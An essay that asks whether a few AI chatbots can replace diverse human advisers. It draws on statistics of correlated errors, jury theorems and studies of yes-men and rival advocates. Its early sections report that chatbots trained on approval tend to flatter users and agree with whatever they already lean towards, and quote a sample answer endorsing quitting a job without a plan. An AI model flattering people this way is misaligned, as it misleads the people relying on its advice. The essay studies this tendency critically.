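# A single AI adviser to millions and the loss of diverse counsel

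## Advisers, flattery and chatbots trained on approval

Independent counsel is advice from several people who tend to make different mistakes. Rulers, patients and company boards have long used it to guard against flattery and honest error. Since late 2022, a very large number of people have begun asking AI chatbots their questions, and most use one of a few products from a few companies. Those companies trained the products partly on human approval, so it is uncertain whether one chatbot, or even several, can replace a group of advisers who see things differently.

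Suppose an accountant has half decided to quit her job and open a bakery, and she asks three friends for advice. One left the same firm two years ago, has never regretted it, and tells her to go. Another lent her money for her flat and thinks she should stay until she has repaid it. The third runs a café and asks what rent she would pay and how many loaves she would have to sell by nine in the morning. All three are fond of her and soften their answers a little. Each also gets something wrong, but their mistakes differ, and by the end of the week she knows she has not looked properly at the rent.

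Then, late one evening, she types the question into a chatbot. She writes that she has been miserable for a year and has some savings, and asks, isn't it time she finally did this? Within seconds she gets an answer that is warm, well organised and in favour. To be careful, she puts the same question to a second chatbot from another company, which is also in favour. She can't tell from the text whether the two answers are independent opinions or the same opinion repeated.

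The accountant is invented, but this kind of approving answer is familiar. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has studied its use for advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) includes, among its examples of bad answers, one saying that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

### Why advisers agree with the people they depend on

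People who ask for advice can tell at once whether the adviser agrees with them. They find out whether the advice was good months later, if at all, and by then other causes have made it hard to judge. So the rewards they give an adviser, such as a promotion, a renewed contract or another dinner invitation, tend to depend more on agreement than on accuracy. An adviser who needs those rewards has a reason to agree, and he can do it without lying. He can mention the points in favour and leave out the one against, or express his doubt so gently that it is mistaken for praise.

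Flattery does harm because the listener can learn little from a flatterer's approval. Suppose a deputy would approve nine in ten of his chief's good plans and eight in ten of the bad ones. If good and bad plans are equally common, his approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 per cent to about 53. His objections are rarer but more informative, since a plan he objects to is twice as likely to be bad as good.

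One remedy is to find an adviser who needs nothing from the person asking. Another is to ask several people, but this works only if they have different reasons for what they say. Three deputies who fear the same chief will all approve the same bad plan, and the third approval adds almost nothing to the first. The accountant's friends do better because affection for her is only one of the influences on them. One has his own past to justify, another has money at stake, and the café owner has seen what a small food business earns. If all three agree, she has some reason to believe them, and the less correlated their errors are, the more reason she has.

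### Sycophancy and the user's leaning

In chatbot research, sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user beyond what the facts or merits support. If the accountant pastes in a budget that leaves out the rent and the chatbot calls it a solid foundation, the answer is sycophantic. The same words would be accurate if the budget were sound, so measuring sycophancy requires judging each answer against the case rather than counting compliments. Anthropic used an automatic classifier, itself a Claude model, to check whether the chatbot was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

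The user's leaning is the opinion or choice that the user already favours and reveals, either by stating it or by how they frame the question. A user who writes "I want to quit, help me plan it" states the leaning, while one who asks "Isn't it time I did something for myself?" implies it. The question "What should someone with five months' savings weigh up before leaving a job?" reveals much less about what the user favours.

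In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of thirty. Before any conversation with a chatbot, participants said which of two options they were leaning towards. In a game where one player decides how much money to give another, for example, the options were to send little or nothing, or to send a substantial amount. Among participants who then decided without a chatbot, the stated leaning predicted the final choice in 29 of the 30 tasks. When participants did talk to the chatbot, it offered more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet the conversations moved choices away from the leaning on average. This result counts against the assumption that a flattering answer must lead to a worse decision.

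### How a company makes an assistant

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, the company feeds the model an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next one more probable. After enough repetitions the model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor adviser. Given the accountant's question, it might produce three more questions of the same kind, as if continuing a page from an internet forum.

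Post-training takes place after a model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Typically the company first gives the model examples of good answers to imitate. It then collects preference data, which are records of the answers that raters preferred. Raters are people, or models standing in for them, who compare or score answers. If the model writes two replies to the accountant, for example, one might congratulate her on her courage and explain how to register a business. The other might ask about the rent and point out that her savings would last five months. The rater's choice between them becomes one item of preference data.

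A model produces too many answers in training for people to read them all, so the company trains a second model, called the reward model, to stand in for human raters. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and it is trained to score the answers that raters preferred above the ones they rejected. The company then has the assistant answer many questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. If raters tended to like a certain tone, the assistant will tend to acquire it, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

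Companies can also reward things other than approval. To make Claude less sycophantic about relationships, Anthropic studied how users push back against unwelcome answers and built artificial conversations around those patterns. It sampled two responses to each conversation and had a separate instance of Claude grade them against its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. But human and model raters alike grade an answer before anyone knows how the bakery did, much as the chief rewards the deputy before the results of the advice are known. This is one reason to expect that training on approval raises agreement.

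### How many people ask, and whom

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). An OpenAI product lead gave the same number on 2 November, according to Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies. The count was about 700 million in July 2025. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures are not comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open an app once and stay away for weeks.

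Estimates of how concentrated chatbot use is depend heavily on what is counted. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports results from the marketing agency Graphite, which counted visits to websites and mobile apps together. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) covers browser visits alone. Both rely on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Drops Below 50%* (2026) reports shares of users, estimated by a rival firm, Sensor Tower.

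| What the estimate counts | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | The three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website and mobile-app visits, six assistants | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Browser visits, seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 93.0% |
| Users of AI assistants | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 84.4% |

Estimates of ChatGPT's share span 35 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because browser counts miss every session in an app, and 89 per cent of sessions in Graphite's data took place on mobile devices, as Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* notes. A count of users gives someone who asks ten questions a day the same weight as someone who asked one last month. None of these figures is very reliable to the decimal point. Graphite leaves out desktop apps because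 it lacks reliable data on them, and it sells services to businesses that want to be visible in search engines and AI answers. The combined share of the three products varies less than any single share, though, and on each measure three companies account for more than four-fifths of use.

ChatGPT's lead is also shrinking on at least one of the measures. Its share of browser visits fell from 71.8 per cent in October 2025 to 56.4 per cent in September 2026, while Gemini's rose from 13.6 to 25 per cent, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). ChatGPT lost no visits over 2026, but its rivals grew faster. A market that moves from one dominant adviser to three is less concentrated, but whether its users get more varied advice depends on how different the three are.

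Most ChatGPT users use whatever model OpenAI sets as the default. In August 2026, the company made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on its free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Earlier that year, ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI counted a little over 50 million subscribers.

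It is harder to establish how much of this use is advice. The largest public study, by Chatterji and colleagues, used OpenAI's records of consumer messages from May 2024 to June 2025. It classed 49 per cent of messages as asking, 40 per cent as doing (the user wants a text or some other product) and 11 per cent as expressing, as summarised in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The biggest topic was "practical guidance", at 28.3 per cent of chats, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. That category covers much more than advice about decisions. It includes how-to questions and tutoring, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring alone at roughly 10 per cent of all messages. In newer data from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance is still among the three leading uses,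 and asking is still the largest category outside work. The share of practical guidance varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts it at 14.7 per cent of an Australian sample, against 28.8 per cent worldwide.

Anthropic used a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, it kept about 639,000, one for each user, and roughly 6 per cent of those qualified. Questions about work and careers made up 26 per cent of the qualifying conversations, second to health and wellness at 27 per cent. Claude's users are not typical of the public, so the 6 per cent figure can't be applied to ChatGPT. But even if only one in a hundred of ChatGPT's weekly users asked such a question in a given week, that would be twelve million people.

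There is also some evidence that users increasingly disclose things about themselves when they ask for help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the work of Chatterji and colleagues, examines 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It reports that conversations combining a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. A user's leaning is most likely to show in these conversations.

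### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on chatbots for independent counsel runs as follows.

1. Several advisers help only if their errors differ.
2. A few models now advise very many people.
3. Those models share a tendency to agree with the user.
4. Asking several of them therefore does not restore what was lost.

The last line needs evidence of its own, even though the "therefore" presents it as following from the others. Two chatbots might both flatter the accountant but differ over whether they mention the rent, and then she would benefit from asking both. The conclusion holds only if the shared tendency is strong enough to outweigh such differences, or if the differences are small to begin with, perhaps because the companies train on similar text and similar preferences or on one another's outputs.

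"What was lost" is also disputable, because it assumes that people who now ask a chatbot used to ask several other people, or would have done. Anthropic found that 22 per cent of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The rest may have had such sources without mentioning them, and transcripts cannot show whom they would have asked instead. Some users told Claude that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. They might otherwise have had no adviser, so they have probably gained from even a mildly flattering one.

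Sycophancy is also an unusual shared error because it does not push everyone towards the same answer. A sycophantic chatbot encourages the accountant to leave, but if her colleague has half decided to stay, it encourages that instead. A model with a mistaken belief about bakery profits, by contrast, would pass it on to anyone who asked. The flattering errors may largely cancel out across a population, but that does not help the accountant, because she takes the same leaning to every chatbot she consults, usually in the same words.

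## What it means for advisers to be independent

The accountant's friends were useful to her because they made different mistakes. Statisticians define this idea exactly. Advisers are independent if, among cases with the same true answer, their errors do not tend to occur together. Suppose that, among plans like hers that would fail, the café owner's approval of a plan makes the former colleague no more likely to approve it. If the same holds among plans that would succeed, the two are independent.

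The condition about the truth is needed because good advisers often agree simply by being right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, illustrate this with a court. If one competent juror thinks the defendant guilty, that raises the probability that he is guilty, and so the probability that a second competent juror thinks so too. The two opinions are correlated, even though neither is faulty. But if we already know that the defendant is guilty, we learn nothing more about the second juror's opinion from the first's, unless something else influences both.

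Advisers can disagree without being independent. Two friends can argue about a loan and both forget to account for the rent, and a man who always contradicts his brother depends entirely on him for his opinions. Separately owned advisers may not be independent either, since two rival banks can forecast house prices from the same official figures and miss the same crash. The same is true of advisers who have never spoken to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Sunny weather could push all the jurors towards the same mistake even if they never spoke.

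### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several people goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows.

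Suppose three independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, and with five advisers this rises to 83.7 per cent. If the three advisers always give the same answer, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, because its answer is the same as each adviser's. If they give the same answer on a random half of the questions and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time.

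Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem can hold despite some correlation between voters. If the average correlation is small enough, the majority still approaches certainty in a large group. In a model by Kaniovski (2008), positive correlation makes a jury less reliable and negative correlation makes it more reliable. For example, if three advisers are each wrong on 30 per cent of questions but no two are ever wrong on the same one, their majority is always right. Kaniovski also found that adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which more members help.

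Adding advisers can eventually make a majority vote less accurate if some questions mislead most advisers. Suppose that each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time on three-quarters of questions, but only 40 per cent of the time on the other quarter, where the available evidence points the wrong way. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each type of question. Each adviser is then right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 80, but beyond eleven the figure falls back towards 75, because a very large panel is almost always right about the ordinary questions and almost always wrong about the misleading ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, holding more of the shared influences fixed makes it more plausible that voters err independently, but less plausible that each of them is still more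 often right than wrong.

The accountant needed only one friend to mention the rent, which she could then check for herself. Independence helps more with this kind of advice than with a vote. If each adviser overlooks the rent 30 per cent of the time, three independent advisers will all overlook it 2.7 per cent of the time, and three identical ones 30 per cent of the time.

### The effective number of advisers

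Many questions call for a number rather than a yes or no, such as how many loaves the bakery will sell by nine, and the client can average the advisers' answers. Suppose there are n advisers, the error in each one's estimate has variance σ² (its average squared distance from its mean), and any two advisers' errors have correlation ρ. The errors are uncorrelated when ρ = 0 and always identical when ρ = 1.

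The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Averaging means dividing the sum by n, which divides its variance by n². The result is

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With m fully independent advisers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of advisers:

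effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Advisers asked | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred advisers are worth less than two independent ones. This is because the variance can be written as σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), and extra advisers reduce only the term divided by n.

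The idea comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes from this that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, although it adds that agreement between experts varies a good deal by field. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call the result surprising and offer an intuition for it.

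*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that the average of professional economic forecasts becomes more accurate as more forecasters join, but the gains shrink quickly. A model in which every pair of forecasters has the same correlation reproduces this pattern.

Treating all advisers as equally correlated is a simplification. Suppose that two of three advisers are copies of each other and the third is independent. A plain average of the three is worth 1.8 independent advisers. A client can get the full value of two by counting the copies as one, but only if she knows they are copies.

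### A bias that all the advisers share

So far the errors have averaged out to zero over many questions. Now suppose that every adviser also overestimates by the same amount b on average. The error of the averaged advice is then b plus the average of the remaining errors, and squaring it and taking the mean gives

mean squared error = b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The number of advisers appears only in the second term, so adding advisers doesn't reduce b². Suppose each friend's estimates of morning sales are 20 loaves too high on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 20. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 28 loaves for one friend and 22 for the average of four independent friends. Adding more friends can never bring it below 20. Without the bias, the error for four friends would be 10.

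Averaging removes neither a common bias nor correlated noise, but the two need different remedies. If the accountant learns from past cases that her friends overestimate by 20 loaves, she can subtract 20. She cannot do this with correlated noise, which makes all the advisers guess too high on one question and too low on the next.

Whether an error is correlated noise or a common bias can depend on whose questions are counted. Sycophancy follows each user's leaning, so it looks like correlated noise when errors are counted over all users, but it is a common bias when only the accountant's questions are counted.

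Averaging helps most when the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Suppose the bakery would really sell 60 loaves by nine. If one adviser says 50 and another says 80, they are off by 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but their mean of 65 is off by only 5. If they say 70 and 80, the errors are the same size, but both estimates are too high, and their mean of 75 is off by 15. The client would then do as well, on average, by picking one adviser at random. Larrick and Soll found that people commonly miss the benefit of bracketing and believe that an average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge.

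An identity called the diversity prediction theorem expresses the same point in squared errors. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. In both pairs above, the average squared error is 250. The estimates of 50 and 80 have a variance of 225, so their average has a squared error of 25. The estimates of 70 and 80 have a variance of 25, so their average has a squared error of 225.

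Correlation and common bias both make bracketing rarer. If advisers' estimates follow a bell curve centred on the truth, two independent advisers bracket it half the time. Two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 bracket it 44 per cent of the time, and at a correlation of 0.8 this falls to 20 per cent. Two independent advisers with a common bias as large as their standard deviation, like the friends who overestimate by 20 loaves, bracket the truth 27 per cent of the time.

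### Shared sources, known hopes and clear evidence

If advisers have all read the same newspaper article and nothing else, a wrong article will mislead most of them together, even if they never meet and each interprets it separately. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires that no shared influence come between the truth and the votes. Jurors in a courtroom violate this assumption because they do not see the crime and all rely on the same body of evidence.

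Suppose several advisers rely on the same article, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and each interprets it correctly 90 per cent of the time. One adviser is then right 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time. Adding advisers cannot raise this above 80 per cent, because the majority of a large panel just repeats what the article implies. A client still sometimes does better with well-informed advisers who share a source than with independent advisers who know little. If three independent advisers rely on rumour and are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 65 per cent of the time, and it would take seventeen of them to pass 80 per cent.

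Advisers who all know what the client hopes to hear may satisfy the definition of independence and still be of little use. Suppose the chief's deputy, who approves nine in ten good plans and eight in ten bad ones, has two colleagues who approve plans at the same rates, and that the three approvals are independent once it is fixed whether a plan is good or bad. If good and bad plans are equally common, approval from all three raises the chance that the plan is good from 50 per cent to 59. The chief would need nineteen such approvals in a row to be 90 per cent sure. The deputies' errors are uncorrelated, but their shared bias towards approval makes them poor advisers here.

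Suppose instead that the chief's enthusiasm varies from day to day, and all three deputies approve more readily when he is keen. Then their errors occur together, and three approvals are worth even less. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, his mood is a common cause unrelated to the evidence, like the weather in the courtroom. If the accountant reveals a leaning to two chatbots, it can affect both answers in this way, even though neither chatbot receives anything from the other.

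Experts can also agree because the evidence is clear. Three radiologists who look at a plainly broken wrist will all report a fracture, and their agreement is no reason to doubt their independence. Two independent advisers who are each right 95 per cent of the time give the same answer to a yes-or-no question 90.5 per cent of the time, and both are wrong only once in 400 questions. Two advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time could agree just as often, but then they would both be wrong on about a quarter of all questions, and the correlation between their errors would be 0.77. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show whether advisers are independent. Someone has to check their answers against the truth and count how often they are wrong together, which is why researchers who compare language models need questions with known answers.

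### When advisers hear one another

Advisers can also lose their independence after forming their opinions, if they learn what the others think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers for some questions, the group's average for others, and every member's estimates so far for the rest.

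The groups' initial estimates were accurate when averaged in the right way. The true number of murders was 198. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean up to 838, but the geometric mean, which gives such guesses less weight, was 174. When students could see the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. Yet these students became more confident than those who had not seen the others' answers.

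Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had become more accurate, so some of their added confidence was justified. The experimenters, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), accepted the improvement in *Reply to Farrell*, but pointed out that it follows from the diversity prediction theorem, by which the average member's error must shrink if the group's error stays the same and its diversity shrinks. They also noted that students had rated their confidence before learning what they had earned. That does not fully answer Farrell, because the estimates had improved whether or not the students knew it. Which side is right depends on how the client uses the advice. A client who will ask only one member of the group does better to ask after the discussion, while one who can hear all twelve gains little from it and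 loses the warning that widely scattered answers would have given.

The claim that the group's average did not improve is less firm than the title suggests. According to a footnote in the original article, the group's error did fall slightly, especially where students saw the average. The article attributes this to the questions, for which the displayed mean was usually too high and the geometric mean too low, so seeing the displayed mean pulled the geometric mean towards the truth.

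Later work found larger benefits. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported that exchanging estimates reliably improved a group's accuracy in networks where no one had outsized influence. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that no arrangement of influence was always best. When a few initial guesses were wildly high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, since a plain average gives those guesses too much weight. Equal influence worked better when the guesses were spread more evenly around their centre.

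These results are evidence against the view that advisers must never hear each other. They are less informative about advisers who share an error from the start, because in all four experiments people made their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

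## Rival advisers in governments and firms

The students in Zurich earned money for coming close to the correct answers, which the experimenters already knew. But a boss who asks her deputy how many units of a new product will sell often has to judge his estimate before any sales figures exist, when she can compare it only with her own.

### How a subordinate becomes a yes-man

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers can end up conforming to a supervisor's opinion when a firm wants effort from them and evaluates them by the supervisor's judgement instead of measured results. This can happen even if the supervisor is not vain.

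The boss cannot see how much effort her deputy puts into research. If she pays him a flat salary, he has no reason to lie but also little reason to work. So she pays him more when his estimate comes close to her own rough impression. The scheme works as long as he knows nothing about that impression. Both are estimating the same sales, so his best guess at her number is his own honest estimate, and careful research brings it closer to hers on average. But a deputy usually knows something about what his boss thinks, and he can earn more by mixing his findings with what he has heard about her view.

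Suppose his research points to sales of 40,000, and he has heard a rumour that she expects about 60,000. His research, her impression and the rumour about her impression each contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 10,000. His research differs from her impression by two errors, his own and hers, while the rumour differs from it by only one. To match her impression as closely as he can, he should give the rumour twice the weight of his research, so he reports about 53,000.

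The boss may take this as support for her 60,000, although averaging his honest finding equally with her own would have given 50,000. Even if she knows he shades his reports, she can't fully correct for this, because she doesn't know exactly what he heard. If she works backwards from his report to his research, her estimate of his finding has a standard deviation of about 22,000 instead of 10,000, which makes it a fifth as informative. If he had heard her exact number, he would repeat it and she would learn nothing.

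The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty. Prendergast found that a firm can sometimes do best by giving up incentive pay and accepting less effort to keep its workers honest. The model also predicts that decisions will be more centralised than they would be if nobody wanted to conform.

Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm does not face this trade-off, because a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. In the example, the boss could ask the deputy for two numbers, his research finding and what he had heard about her opinion. She would combine them with the weights above and pay him according to how close the result came to her own figure. He could then truthfully report 40,000 and 60,000 without losing money. But he would earn the same by reporting 50,000 and 55,000, which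 combine to the same result, so this contract removes his reason to lie without giving him a reason to tell the truth.

Block (2001) objected in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that firms run on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the serious problem is in government, where little or nothing punishes reliance on yes-men. Competition may well remove a firm that tolerates more conformity than its rivals, but the rivals will also have yes-men if all firms have to judge their staff before results arrive.

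### Two experts with known biases

The deputy cares only about his pay, but many advisers also care about the decision itself, as when a department head wants a larger budget. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) asked when a decision maker gains from consulting a second such adviser after the first.

For example, a mayor has to decide how much to spend on repairing a bridge. She thinks it equally likely that the repairs will require nothing, 30 million or 50 million. Her director of works and her treasurer both know the true figure, but the director would like her to spend 12 million more than necessary and the treasurer would like her to spend 12 million less. Each is less satisfied the further her spending is from the amount he wants.

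Suppose she asks only the director, and the bridge needs 30 million but he wants her to spend 42. If she believed whatever he told her, he would say 50, because 50 is closer to 42 than 30 is. She knows this, so when he says 50, she cannot tell whether it is true. The best she can do is spend 40 whenever he says the bridge needs work. He does tell the truth when it needs nothing, because he would then want 12, which is closer to 0 than to 40.

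Now the mayor adds a second official with the same bias as the director. This official could expose the exaggeration, but he also wants 42 and prefers 50 to 30, so he confirms it, and the mayor learns nothing from the second report.

If she instead asks the treasurer after the director has spoken, she can spend the director's figure when the treasurer accepts it and nothing when he objects. Suppose the bridge needs 30 and the treasurer wants to spend 18. If the director says 30, the treasurer accepts, because 18 is closer to 30 than to 0. If the director claims 50, the treasurer objects, because 18 is closer to 0 than to 50, and the director gets nothing. The director therefore does better to say 30. When the bridge needs 50, the treasurer wants 38, so he accepts a figure of 50.

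| Whom the mayor consults | She spends, if the bridge needs 0 | If it needs 30 | If it needs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director alone | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Director and an official with the same bias | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Treasurer alone | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Director, then treasurer | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Neither adviser alone would tell her everything, but together they do. The rule makes sense only if she takes an objection to mean that the bridge needs nothing. Nothing in the example tests that belief, because neither adviser objects when both behave as predicted.

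In Krishna and Morgan's own model, the right decision can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, and one round of advice never reveals the whole truth. The director can inflate his claim because he expects the treasurer to object. For example, if every objection cut his figure by 24 million, he could ask for 36 million too much and still get his extra 12 million after the treasurer objected. Even so, Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts is always beneficial when their biases are opposite and never beneficial when their biases are in the same direction. With opposite biases, a longer debate in which the experts answer each other can bring out the full truth.

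These results depend on strong assumptions. Both experts know the truth exactly, the decision maker knows how each is biased, the experts can say anything without penalty, and she cannot check what they tell her. Because the first expert already knows everything the second does, the second can help only by keeping the first honest. In practice, two advisers with the same bias may know different things, so the second can still be useful. The accountant's two chatbots fit the model only loosely, since they have no stake in the bakery and do not know whether it will succeed.

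Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, add differences in information. Their leader can consult an ally, who shares her views but whose information is imprecise or overlaps with hers, or a more biased outsider, whose information is independent, more precise, or both. As a rough illustration, suppose the leader and each adviser make estimates with a standard error of 10, and she averages her own estimate with the one she receives. An ally whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with hers reduces her typical error only to 9.5. An outsider with independent errors reduces it to 7.1, so he is the better choice unless he slants his advice by more than about 12.6 in one direction.

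Advisers in a laboratory experiment behaved in a less orderly way than the mayor's. In *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming* (2016), Minozzi and Woon had two senders, whose preferences were private, advise a receiver at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the rounds went on, until their messages conveyed little. The receivers had a harder task than the mayor, because she knows what each of her advisers wants.

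### Multiple advocacy

Governments usually have rival advisers because departments want different things. The political scientist Alexander George proposed using that rivalry through multiple advocacy, in which a leader hears several well-resourced advisers argue for different options before deciding. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) gave the executive three tasks: make sure that someone argues for each option worth considering, make up for differences in the advisers' resources, and find and correct faults in the process before they affect the choice.

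The leader makes the final decision. Advocates come from different parts of the organisation or, if necessary, from outside it. A custodian manages the debate; in the American government this would be the president's assistant for national security. The custodian looks for options no one is defending and advisers no one is listening to. He should not argue for a policy or carry one out, because that would give him a reason to favour one side.

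George attached three conditions to the procedure. First, no advocate should have far weaker resources than the others. These resources include staff, information, access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. Second, the leader must take part, because subordinates cannot regulate a contest among their equals. Third, there must be enough time for argument. George acknowledged that a crisis strains the procedure just when a balanced examination of the options matters most.

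Assigning someone to object takes fewer resources, but George doubted that such devil's advocates achieve much. He cited James Thomson's account of how Lyndon Johnson's administration "domesticated" its in-house doubters during the Vietnam War. Colleagues can discount an objection when they know the objector is only doing his job. An advocate in George's scheme argues for an option he wants and has the means to support it.

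There was some experimental evidence that conflicting aims can harm a group as well as help it. Joseph Bower had simulated 58 budgeting committees of three Harvard business students each. In some, the members shared the same goals, and in others their goals differed. Bower recognised that severe conflict could prevent a group from agreeing. George pointed out that these groups decided by majority or unanimity and apparently had no leader. He suggested that a leader who made the decision after the debate might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock.

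### The historical cases

George's evidence came mainly from American foreign policy decisions. The most useful comparison is between John F. Kennedy's approval of the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and his handling of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Two of George's students assessed both decisions against nine principles for leading a discussion, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution after the group has found one. They concluded that Kennedy had violated most of the principles in the first case and followed them in the second. Comparing decisions by the same president removes some differences between the cases. But the students knew which decision had turned out well, and Kennedy had learned from the first by the time he faced the second.

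In 1954, Admiral Radford proposed American air strikes to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. General Ridgway strongly opposed intervention, and President Eisenhower decided against it. George considered the debate unusually vigorous and effective, but added that none of the participants had an adequate analysis of the situation. Ridgway seems to have submitted his detailed report only after the decision. The case is therefore better evidence that opposition can restrain a leader than that debate produces good information.

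The process can fail if leaders seek other information too late or if an adviser does not press his doubts. In 1965, Washington sought an alternative source of information only after it had decided to send troops into the Dominican Republic. In early November 1950, during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson feared Chinese intervention and considered a change in General MacArthur's orders, but he did not press for one. His fear faded after the Chinese forces withdrew from contact, and they attacked in strength late that month.

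George tried to judge how a decision was made separately from how it turned out, since later events can ruin a sensible choice. He also admitted that his evidence came from a special class of decisions and that the theory needed a broader base.

### Destler's objections and George's reply

Destler's *Comment* (1972), published in the same journal issue, argued that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but had paid very little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to play it. Cabinet members do not have to make room for a rival just because the custodian asks them to. George had cited Robert Cutler, who managed the National Security Council for Eisenhower, as an example of a well-defined role. Destler replied that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than George's custodian would need.

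Destler quoted Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between conflicting advisers. The president will hesitate to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on an option, and he will listen more closely to the person who must carry out the decision. This makes it difficult to give advisers an equal hearing, even if they have equal staff and time. Officials who lose the argument can still obstruct the policy when it is carried out.

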